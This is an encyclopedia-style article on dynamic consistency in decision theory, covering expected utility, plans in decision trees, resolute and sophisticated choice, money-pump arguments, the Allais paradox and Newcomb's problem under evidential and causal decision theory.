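# Dynamic consistency and whether to accept every favourable offer

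## Favourable offers, plans and dynamic consistency

A person who makes several choices over time is dynamically consistent if, at each later choice, she still judges the rest of the plan she first thought best to be the best option. Decision theory, a branch of philosophy and economics, studies how someone should choose when she cannot be sure what will follow. Its orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility, which seems to imply that she should accept any deal that would leave her better off on average. This implication is disputed because, in some cases, a person who accepts each good deal as it comes ends up worse off than one who settles on a plan and follows it.

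### Expected utility

A utility is a number for how much the chooser values an outcome, and a probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how confident she is that something is so. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

Here A is the act, S₁ to Sₘ are the ways the world might be, and each O is the outcome of A if the world is that way. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat, which is as likely to be seaworthy as not. A year aboard has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and a year at home has a utility of 100 either way. The expected utility of a year aboard is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so the person should choose the boat.

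The utilities come from preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so the size of the gap between two utilities is meaningful only relative to other gaps.

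A common assumption is that utility is the natural logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of utility, so an extra dollar adds less for someone who already has many. Suppose someone with this utility function has $100, which gives her a utility of ln 100, or about 4.61. Somebody offers her a bet on a fair coin that pays her $110 on heads and costs her $50 on tails. If she accepts, she has an even chance of ending with $210 or $50, so her expected utility is ½ ln 210 + ½ ln 50, or about 4.63, slightly more than if she declines. Holding the bet is as good to her as having $102.47 for certain.

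The bet is a favourable offer, meaning that accepting it has higher expected utility than refusing it, given what she now believes and what she already holds. What she already holds is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether an offer is favourable.

### Trees, plans and learning

A single decision fits in a table, with a row for each act and a column for each way the world might be. Decision theorists draw a series of decisions as a tree. The chooser picks the branch at some forks, called choice points, and chance determines it at the rest.

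Suppose our bettor gets the same offer on two separate tosses, with the second offer coming only after any bet on the first is settled. She may then have $210, $50 or, if she turned the first bet down, her original $100. Including the first offer, there are four possible choice points. A plan (or policy, or strategy) lists what to do at every choice point she might reach. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, the economist Hammond (2026) likens a plan to a player's strategy in a game. Two options at each of four points make sixteen plans, but many differ only at choice points she would never reach by following them. Only six plans differ in what may happen to her.

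| Plan | Possible final wealth | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both bets | $100 | 4.61 |
| Refuse the first, accept the second | $210 or $50 | 4.63 |
| Accept the first, refuse the second | $210 or $50 | 4.63 |
| Accept the first; accept the second only after a win | $320, $160 or $50 | 4.67 |
| Accept the first; accept the second only after a loss | $210, $160 or $0 | −∞ |
| Accept both, whatever happens | $320, $160 or $0 | −∞ |

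The logarithm falls without limit as wealth nears zero, so for this chooser no gain makes up for a risk of total ruin. Her best plan is to take the first bet, and the second only if she wins the first.

She worked that out with her prior, the probabilities she held before learning anything. It gives each of the four pairs of results a probability of 1/4. The standard way to update these probabilities when she learns something, E, is to conditionalise. Her new probability of X is then her old probability of X given E, which is the old probability of X and E together divided by the old probability of E. When she learns that the first coin landed heads, her probability of two heads therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/4 ÷ 1/2, which is 1/2.

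Suppose she forgets the plan and decides afresh at each later choice point. After a win she has $210. Accepting the second bet has an expected utility of 5.42 and refusing it 5.35, so she accepts. After a loss she has $50, and accepting would risk all of it, so she refuses. These are the choices she planned, so she is dynamically consistent in this problem. Her choices must match the plan because its expected utility, 4.67, is the average of its values after a win (5.42) and after a loss (3.91), so a better choice on either branch would also improve the whole plan.

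Definitions of dynamic consistency vary slightly. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) requires the plan that was optimal beforehand to keep seeming optimal at any later time. Hammond instead requires actual behaviour at later points of the decision tree to match planned behaviour. Someone who sticks to a plan she no longer thinks best is therefore consistent by Hammond's definition but inconsistent by the 2013 paper's.

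The instruction to maximise expected utility can be understood in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Read literally, this means choosing act by act. At each choice point the chooser ranks the acts then available, using what she knows by then. Alternatively, she could rank whole plans once, at the outset, and carry out the best. In the example with two tosses, it makes no difference which she does. How the two fit together in general is contested, and Steele, in *Dynamic Decision Theory*, describes the relationship between one-shot and dynamic models of choice as controversial.

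### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A chooser who foresees that she will later want to abandon her plan has to decide now what to do about it. For example, an employee wants a decent retirement, but each payday she would rather spend her contribution on a small indulgence and start saving next month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains this by the extra weight people give to rewards that are close at hand. She prefers saving to spending when payday is some way off, but reverses that preference as it arrives.

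Her employer offers a scheme that would move part of her pay into a retirement fund, starting in a month, with a large penalty for withdrawals. From today's perspective, her best option is to stay out of the scheme and save on her own, so that she could use the money in an emergency. Joining the scheme is second best, and staying out and then spending the money is worst.

A naive chooser assumes that every path through the tree is open to her and sets off along the one she likes best. She stays out of the scheme, fully intending to save, and when payday comes she spends the money. (The naive sailors in Hammond's retelling of the story of Odysseus and the Sirens go wrong even earlier. Their tree has a fork for sailing near the island or avoiding it, and no fork at the island itself, where the singing will tempt them to stay and die.)

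A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best present act given those predictions. She reasons backwards from payday, sees that she would spend the money, rules out that path, and joins the scheme, and so gets her second-best outcome. The penalty makes it expensive for her to change her mind later, whereas binding in the strict sense irrevocably fixes one's own later choices. Odysseus binds himself when he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release.

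A resolute chooser stays out of the scheme and plans to save. On payday a fresh comparison favours spending, but she saves as planned. She alone gets the outcome that all the choosers ranked first, and she does so without paying a penalty or binding herself in advance. The philosopher Edward McClennen built a theory of rational choice on this idea.

Resolute choice may not be a real option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory doubts that it makes sense to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an old plan. If the saver cares about keeping her commitments, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and on payday she prefers to save. If she doesn't care about them, it is hard to see why she would save. The entry suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have in mind a different kind of decision tree, in which the person isn't free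 at later "choice points" to follow her preferences at the time. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises a more practical worry, about whether people are psychologically capable of resolute choice. In that account, the sophisticated chooser treats her future selves as players in a game with interests of their own, and the resolute chooser gets them to cooperate.

The two encyclopedia entries also disagree about where resoluteness applies. The one on dynamic choice includes the retirement saver among the people resoluteness might help. The one on decision theory says that resolute and sophisticated choice differ only under conditions that Ulysses (the Roman name for Odysseus) does not meet, since the Sirens' song changes what he wants. The failure of a plan is perhaps easy to explain when the person's desires have changed, and it would be more troubling if they had not.

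### Two bets on one toss

Even in plain betting, the bettor with $100, whose desires never change, can easily misapply the advice to "accept every favourable offer". Suppose that two bookmakers each offer her the bet that pays $110 on heads and costs $50 on tails, and that both bets are on the same coin toss. If she evaluates each offer as though the other did not exist, accepting scores 4.63 by her own measure and declining scores 4.61, so she takes both. Heads then leaves her with $320 and tails with nothing. Each acceptance looked like an improvement, but together they give her an even chance of ruin, which is infinitely bad by her measure.

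She mistakenly judged the second offer as if she had only $100, when she already had $100 and a bet on the coin. From that position, refusing the second bet has an expected utility of 4.63 and accepting it −∞, so the second offer was not favourable to someone who had accepted the first.

The infinity exaggerates the problem, but the problem arises without it. Suppose the second bookmaker offers a bet of half the size, which pays $55 or costs $25. By itself, this bet is better than the full one, with an expected utility of 4.68. But adding it to the full bet lowers her expected utility from 4.63 to 4.40, which is worse than if she had refused both bets and kept her $100.

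People do make this kind of mistake. Economists call it narrow bracketing, which means evaluating each decision separately when the results will add up. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants face two decisions on one sheet of paper. In the first they choose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10. In the second they choose between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Many people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss. Someone who does both ends up £2.40 ahead one time in four and £7.60 behind the other three. The opposite choices would leave her £2.50 ahead one time in four and £7.50 behind the other three, which is ten pence better in either case.

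With real money at stake, 28% of Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory participants chose the worse pair. When the experimenters listed the four possible combinations, no laboratory participant did. This is strong evidence that presenting the choices separately caused the error, since no sensible attitude to risk would make anyone prefer to be ten pence poorer.

The gambles in that experiment are independent of one another, whereas the bookmakers' two bets win and lose together. Linked bets make it easier to lead someone into a bad combination. Rabin and Weizsäcker restate Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, unless a narrow bracketer values every gamble at exactly its average payout, some series of linked gambles will lead her to a combination plainly worse than another she could have had. They then prove that a single pair of independent decisions is enough, unless her aversion to risk is the same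 at every range of outcomes. Someone with logarithmic utility does not meet that condition, because she becomes less averse to risking a $50 loss as she grows richer.

Whether an offer is favourable depends on future offers as well as bets already made. Suppose she knows that a second bookmaker will later offer a better bet on the same toss, one that pays $110 on heads and costs only $40 on tails. If she takes the first bet, she will have to refuse the second, since the two together would leave her with $10 on tails, and her expected utility will stay at 4.63. If she waits and takes only the second, it will be 4.72. So the first offer is not favourable to her, even though taking it would be better than keeping her present $100 without betting. This requires no new principle, because whether an offer is favourable depends on her beliefs, including what she expects to happen next and what she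 expects to do about it.

Applied with that much care, the slogan gives good advice in every case so far. But in all of these cases, what the bettor would do after a loss has no effect on what she receives after a win, so she can improve one branch of the tree without damaging another. Philosophers have described other cases, in which rewards depend on predictions of the chooser's behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already put money in a box, or left it empty, according to a forecast of what the chooser will take. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks her for money after a coin has fallen one way, and would have rewarded her if it had fallen the other way, but only if she is someone who pays when asked. She may have counted everything she holds and expects, and her desires may never have changed. What should she do if every offer is still favourable, but accepting them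 all is worse than another plan she could have followed from the start?

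## Why accepting offers one at a time was thought safe, 1937 to 1988

For much of the twentieth century, decision theorists had good reason to think this question would never come up. A series of results, from a betting argument of 1937 to a theorem of 1988, suggested that someone who maximises expected utility afresh at every choice will carry out the best plan without trying to.

### Adding bets together

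The Italian mathematician de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, argued that a person's degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability, because otherwise a bookmaker could sell her a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone whose confidence is 0.51 in both a statement and its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the same for one that pays $1 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $1.02 and receives $1 whether the statement is true or false.

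However, she has agreed only that each bet is worth 51 cents by itself. To guarantee her loss, the bookmaker also needs what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, which says that if she ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for the two together. Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* traces the objection to this step back to the philosophers Henry Kyburg, in 1978, and Frederic Schick, in 1986. Someone who already holds the first bet might notice that the second would guarantee a loss, and turn it down.

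The principle is false for the bettor with logarithmic utility, who would gladly take either of two bets on a coin but whom the pair could ruin. It is true for someone whose utility is linear in money, which means that each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility however many she has. If X₁ to Xₙ are her gains from n bets, and E stands for the average weighted by probability, then

E(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) = E(X₁) + E(X₂) + … + E(Xₙ)

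This holds even when the bets are on the same event. The two bets that could ruin the logarithmic bettor have an average gain of $30 each. Together they win $220 or lose $100, for an average gain of $60. So for this chooser any finite number of favourable bets makes a favourable package. The package can't be a sure loss either, since a set of bets that loses in every case has a negative average. (With infinitely many bets, the sums can behave differently.)

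For other utility functions, a weaker guarantee holds if the chooser takes into account what she already holds when judging each offer. Each favourable offer she accepts then raises the expected utility of her whole position, so a finite series of them leaves her better off in expectation than when she started. But she might have done better by waiting, and she may learn something between offers.

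### Choosing after learning something

Suppose the person thinking of living on a boat can first get a surveyor's report, which is right 80% of the time whether or not the boat is seaworthy. After a good report, her probability that it is seaworthy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a year aboard has an expected utility of 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 20 = 164. After a bad report, the expected utility of a year aboard is 56. Staying at home has an expected utility of 100, so if she decides act by act, she will move aboard after a good report and stay at home after a bad one.

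She could also have ranked the four possible plans before seeing the report. Good and bad reports are equally likely, so following the surveyor's advice is worth 0.5 × 164 + 0.5 × 100 = 132. Ignoring the report is worth the original 110 if she moves aboard or 100 if she stays at home, and doing the opposite of the advice is worth 78. Following the advice is therefore the best plan, and it is also what she would choose after reading the report.

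This is no accident of the numbers. Write s for an observation she might make, P(s) for its prior probability, and f(s) for the act that plan f prescribes after s. The value of the plan, judged beforehand, is

V(f) = Σₛ P(s) · EU(f(s) | s)

where Σₛ means a sum over all the possible observations, and EU(a | s) is the expected utility of act a once she has conditionalised on s. To derive the formula, start from the plan's expected utility by the prior, which adds up P(s and state) · u(f(s), state) for every observation and every state of the world. Since P(s and state) equals P(s) · P(state | s), grouping the terms by observation gives V(f).

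The act planned for s appears only in the term for s. What she plans to do after a bad report doesn't affect how likely a good one is, or what she gets after it. So she maximizes the total by maximizing each term, which means choosing the act with the highest expected utility given s. An act-by-act chooser does the same once she has observed s. Conversely, a plan that prescribes a worse act after some observation with positive probability is not the best plan, because substituting the better act would raise that term without changing the others.

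When there are several rounds of learning and choosing, the same reasoning applies backwards from the end. We find the best act at each of the last choices and replace the choice with the value of that act. The choices just before them are then the last, and we repeat the step.

Good's theorem about free information follows from the same step. Ignoring an observation amounts to following a plan that prescribes one act whatever she observes. Plans of that kind are among the plans open to her, so the best of them can't beat the best plan overall:

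Σₛ maxₐ P(s) · EU(a | s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · EU(a | s)

The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. In the example they are 132 and 110, so the surveyor's report is worth 22 units of utility to her. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever she observes.

The British statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967, in a three-page note. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, lists several people who had reached the result before Good, including Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper.

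Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states the theorem's conditions explicitly. The chooser must be sure that she will conditionalise on what she observes and then pick the best act. Observing must also not change the facts, as striking a match to check that it is dry uses up the match. A chooser who treats her own acts as evidence of what a predictor has done may refuse even free information.

### Changing tastes

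The proof also requires her to use the same utilities at the later choice as she used to rank the plans. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz described what happens when the utilities differ. According to Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Strotz's consumer picks the spending plan that looks best today and later departs from it, even though everything, including her future desires, has turned out as she expected.

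The retirement saver's kind of discounting can cause this. Suppose she values a reward by dividing it by one plus the number of months she must wait, and she can have $100 on a certain date or $150 a month later. Six months before that date, the smaller reward is worth 100/7, or about 14, and the larger one 150/8, or about 19, so she plans to wait for the $150. When the date arrives, the $100 is worth 100 to her and the $150 only 75, so she takes the $100. If she instead took 20% off for each month of waiting, the larger reward would always be worth 1.2 times as much as the smaller, and she would never switch. Strotz showed that when the discount depends only on the length of the wait, only a constant rate always prevents such reversals.

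A person's choices can also change her tastes. In 1976, Hammond gave the example of someone who would most like to take an addictive drug while it is harmless and then stop, but who won't want to stop once she has started. Hammond treated this as the same problem as Strotz's, since in both cases a preference reverses between planning and acting.

### From consistency to expected utility

Someone with stable tastes can still be inconsistent if they don't maximise expected utility. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, used this to argue that people should maximise it.

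The argument relies mainly on three premises. The first, which Hammond calls consequentialism, is that only consequences matter, so if two decision trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both. The second is that what is acceptable at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead. The third is that the chooser's rule applies to every finite tree.

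Hammond derives the independence axiom from these premises. If someone prefers X to Y, the axiom requires her to prefer a lottery that gives X with probability p, and otherwise Z, to one that gives Y with probability p, and otherwise Z. Suppose she faces a tree in which chance moves first. With probability 1 − p she gets Z, and with probability p she reaches a choice between X and Y. By the second premise she should treat that choice as if it were the whole problem, so she takes X. In a second tree, she must choose between the two lotteries at the outset. She can reach the same consequences as in the first tree, so by the first premise she must choose the lottery with X.

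*Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* then proves that adding a premise of continuity makes her an expected-utility maximiser. Continuity means that a small change in the odds can't abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable. Continuity is the more technical part of the argument, and most of the controversy has been about independence.

### Allais preferences in a tree

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence. In his example, somebody draws one of 100 tickets at random, and the prize for each ticket depends on the lottery chosen.

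| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A, because B makes them millionaires for certain, and C to D, because the chances of winning are similar and C's prize is much bigger. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Tickets 1–89 pay the same in A as in B, so preferring B requires 0.11·u($1m) to be greater than 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0). They also pay the same in C as in D, so preferring C requires the reverse.

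Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) spreads the choice between C and D over time for a chooser named Frieda. There is an 89% chance that she gets nothing. Otherwise she learns that her ticket is one of the last eleven, and chooses between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, planning to gamble gives her lottery C, and planning to take the sure million gives her lottery D. She prefers C, so she plans to gamble. But if she reaches the choice, the million is now certain, and she takes it.

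Frieda's tastes haven't changed, and she has learned only something her plan provided for. If she preferred the gamble at that point, she would still be inconsistent, because she would break her plan in the tree where tickets 1–89 pay $1 million. Beforehand she prefers B, which requires taking the sure million if she gets to choose. An expected-utility maximiser avoids this inconsistency. At the choice point she compares u($1m) with 10/11·u($5m) + 1/11·u($0), and beforehand she made the same comparison with both sides multiplied by 0.11 and the same constant added to each.

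The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa had used a similar case in 1968 to argue against Allais preferences. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. At 8.55 the chooser announces whether she would take the sure million or the gamble if she drew a white ball. At 9.05, after drawing a white ball, she chooses. Raiffa asked whether the choice should depend on the prize for an orange ball, and whether the announcement should differ from the choice. Anyone who answers no to both questions must give up the Allais preferences.

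### Money pumps

Raiffa's questions appeal to intuition. A money-pump argument goes further by describing offers that would lead someone to pay for something she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) sets out to defend the axioms of expected utility with such arguments.

The opening example is a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean charges her $20 for each swap to a contract she prefers. After three swaps, she has her original contract again and has paid $60.

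Had the professor known what was coming, she could have stopped partway. Gustafsson therefore describes another sequence, which works on people with foresight. In the professor's case, she holds the full professorship, and the dean first offers to let her keep it, with no further offers, for $20. If she refuses, the dean offers her the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She can see that she would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would leave her with the assistant post. She prefers the associate post to that, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first would therefore leave her with the associate post, and she prefers the full professorship even at $20, so she pays. She could have kept the job for nothing by refusing all three offers.

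Gustafsson's argument against Allais preferences has a similar form. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether the chooser holds lottery D or lottery A. For $2, a dealer will exchange D for C after heads, or A for B after tails. She prefers C to D and B to A, so she would pay in either case. Before the toss, her overall chances if she makes no exchange are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. If she makes whichever exchange she is offered, she has the same chances and $2 less. Foreseeing this, she will pay the dealer $1 at the outset to make no offers. However the toss and the lottery turn out, she is then $1 poorer than if she had turned everything down.

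The dealings end once the agent pays the dollar, so Gustafsson needn't assume anything about how the agent would behave after making a mistake. This makes the argument harder to reject than older money pumps. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump, in which the exploiter runs an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something up.

### Do past risks still count?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the premise that only the part of the decision tree still ahead matters. He argues that a risk someone ran and survived is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but is still relevant. On his view, when Frieda reaches her choice, she should still compare the whole of lottery C with the whole of lottery D, including the 89% chance of nothing that she has just escaped. She prefers C, so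 she gambles as planned and is dynamically consistent while keeping her Allais preferences.

The drawback is that two people with the same desires, facing the same final choice, might rightly choose differently because of prizes that neither can now win. Frieda would gamble if the first 89 tickets had paid nothing, but would take the million if they had paid a million. That seems odd when she cares only about money. Yet if the value of a gamble depends on how its parts combine, it is hard to see why drawing a ticket should end that dependence. Gustafsson's argument doesn't settle the matter, because it relies on the premise about the tree that Machina denies.

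Thoma challenges the argument differently, by asking what Frieda's ends are. Frieda might value uncertain prospects for their own sake. If the prospects that matter are those still open to her, taking the sure million serves her ends, and it is no failing that she once preferred something else. If the original prospects matter instead, she ought to gamble and can ignore her present preference without fault. Either way, she has no reason to satisfy both of Hammond's demands at once.

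Alternatively, Frieda might care only about how much money she ends up with. Then a sure loss is a real failing, and she is open to one because she would pay a small fee at the start to bind herself to the gamble, when she could have gambled later without paying. But her preference for the sure million is then only one of several reasonable attitudes to risk. Thoma compares this to the Cookie Monster deciding whether to give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win it 100, where either answer seems sensible. So Frieda can act against her preference, gamble as planned and save the fee, without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

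Gustafsson shares the earlier doubt about resolute choice, which is that acting against one's own preference is irrational. If a person instead revises her preferences to avoid the loss, Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument, which was directed at her original preferences. Thoma's reasoning is a good answer to the doubt about resolute choice if a preference between gambles is merely a way of pursuing money, but not if it is the person's considered judgement about what to do. The case for requiring everyone to maximise expected utility is therefore unsettled.

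### What the proof assumes

That dispute is about people who don't maximise expected utility. For someone who does, act-by-act choice carries out the best plan, provided that:

1. She makes finitely many choices. The proof works backwards from the last choice, and an endless sequence of offers may not have one.
2. She remembers what she has learned and chosen, and conditionalises on what she learns. Otherwise the probabilities she uses at a choice point are not the ones that appear in the plan's value.
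3. Her utilities stay the same. Strotz's consumer and Hammond's addict both violate this assumption.
4. What she receives on one branch of the tree does not depend on what she would do on another, or on a prediction of her choice. If it does, an act that raises one term of the sum may lower a different term, and maximising the terms one at a time need not maximise the total.

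## Newcomb's problem and the extra thousand dollars, 1969 to 1981

The last of these assumptions fails in a puzzle that the American physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969.

A chooser stands before two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all this, and also that the predictor forecasts correctly for 99% of the people who take one box and 99%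 of those who take both. Suppose she cares only about the money and her utility is linear in it.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

She gets the opaque box whatever she decides, so in effect she is offered an extra $1,000 for nothing. Whether the offer is favourable depends on how she should work out expected utility when her own choice is evidence of what is in the box.

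### Evidence and causes

Weighting outcomes by the unconditional probabilities of states can lead to bad decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids this mistake by using the probability of each state given the act, and causal decision theory (CDT) does so by using only states that the act cannot influence.

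EDT: EU(A) = Σₖ P(k | A) · u(A, k)

CDT: EU(A) = Σₖ P(k) · u(A, k)

A is an act, k is a state, and u(A, k) is the utility of doing A in that state. In CDT, each k describes how the things the chooser cares about depend on what she does. One such state for the student is that he would pass if he studied and fail if he didn't. The more probable this state is, the stronger his reason to study. The American philosopher David Lewis presented this version of CDT in 1981. Robert Stalnaker had proposed a similar solution to Newcomb's problem in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in a 1978 paper.

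In Newcomb's problem, both theories can use the same two states: the million is in the box or it isn't. By EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it isn't:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By CDT, her choice can't affect a forecast that the predictor has already made, so the million has the same probability, q, in both calculations:

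One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for any value of q. The extra $1,000 is therefore a favourable offer under CDT and a very unfavourable one under EDT.

Nozick favoured taking both boxes and defended that answer with a story about inheritance, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease in middle age and a leaning towards scholarly life. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he decides to play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the son's choice of career can't change who his father is. He also admitted that a parallel case alone can't settle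 the matter, since whatever makes one case clearer than the other might also justify a different answer.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds another argument for two-boxing, in which the chooser has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay her more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. The chooser knows this in advance, so it seems she should take both boxes. An evidentialist can agree that the friend would signal "both" and still point out that people who take this advice nearly always find the opaque box empty.

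Two-boxers rely on what would happen if she chose differently and the past stayed as it was. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that people don't always keep the past fixed when they talk about what would have happened. Suppose a man who insists on eight hours' sleep got up at eight. We might well think that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed two hours earlier. In the same sense, if she had taken one box, the predictor would have forecast it. But the paper allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the sense they intend, so the dispute is about which sense should guide a choice.

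### How people divide

Nozick observed in 1969 that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on which answer is right. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the others thought the problem impossible or inconsistent, and five recommended cheating.

Philosophers lean the other way. The latest PhilPapers Survey is from 2020, when Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Some skipped the question about Newcomb's problem or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. Among the remaining 1,071, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 39% for two boxes, 31% for one box and 31% for some other answer. (Respondents could endorse more than one answer.)

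Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a separate analysis of the data, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Two-boxing may look better on closer study, or people who already think in causal terms may be more likely to take up decision theory.

### How the predictor might work

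Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames the long stalemate on a failure to think about the problem concretely. EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so it conflicts with CDT even when the predictor is far from perfect. Neal expects that many people would still take one box if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, whereas Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both.

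A moderately accurate predictor could work with present technology by sorting people into categories, finding out how often people in each category take one box, and forecasting accordingly. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a group where 5% would take one box, and the other 20% are in a group where 55% would. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Its forecasts are then correct about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth $770,000 under EDT and two-boxing is worth $231,000.

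Some evidence suggests that people are predictable enough for this. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had forecast their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The program did not exist, but a simple rule applied to those answers afterwards would have been right about 70% of the time. Neal notes that this figure is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people. The stakes were about a dollar, and 65% took one box.

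Neal argues that the chooser should take both boxes when the predictor works from categories, because the forecast then depends on how other people like her have behaved. Her choice can be a clue to their behaviour but can't change it.

She must also not know too much, or her choice won't even be a clue. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) about a game show whose oracle is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She says yes, takes both boxes and wins just $1,000. She was right to take both by EDT as well, although the story seems meant to mock her for it. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she could have worked out that the opaque box was empty.

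Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts in detail to make nearly perfect forecasts. If functionalism is true, and a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious. The person deciding couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she were the simulation, her choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so Neal concludes that even by CDT she should take one box. If, for example, she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and wants the original to be rich in both cases, one-boxing gives her an even chance of securing the million and an even chance of giving up $1,000. If the predictor ran several unreliable simulations, she might do best to choose at random.

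The case for one box depends on functionalism and on the claim that only a full simulation would be accurate enough. The case for two boxes makes the causal answer easier to accept, but it gives a committed evidentialist no new reason to accept it. She can agree with Neal about how the predictor works and still point out that, among people who know no more than she does, those who take one box win more on average.

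### Before and after the forecast

Suppose a causal chooser learns about the problem before the predictor studies her, and someone offers to bind her to taking one box. Binding herself would influence the forecast, and that effect counts under CDT. If she is bound, she can expect $990,000. If she isn't, she knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor will probably foresee it, so she can expect $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to be bound.

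Once the predictor has set up the boxes, she would pay up to $1,000 to escape her commitment to one-box. She couldn't profit by planning this, because the predictor would probably foresee the escape too. If nobody offers to bind her, she will take both boxes, even though she can see in advance that one-boxing is the best plan.

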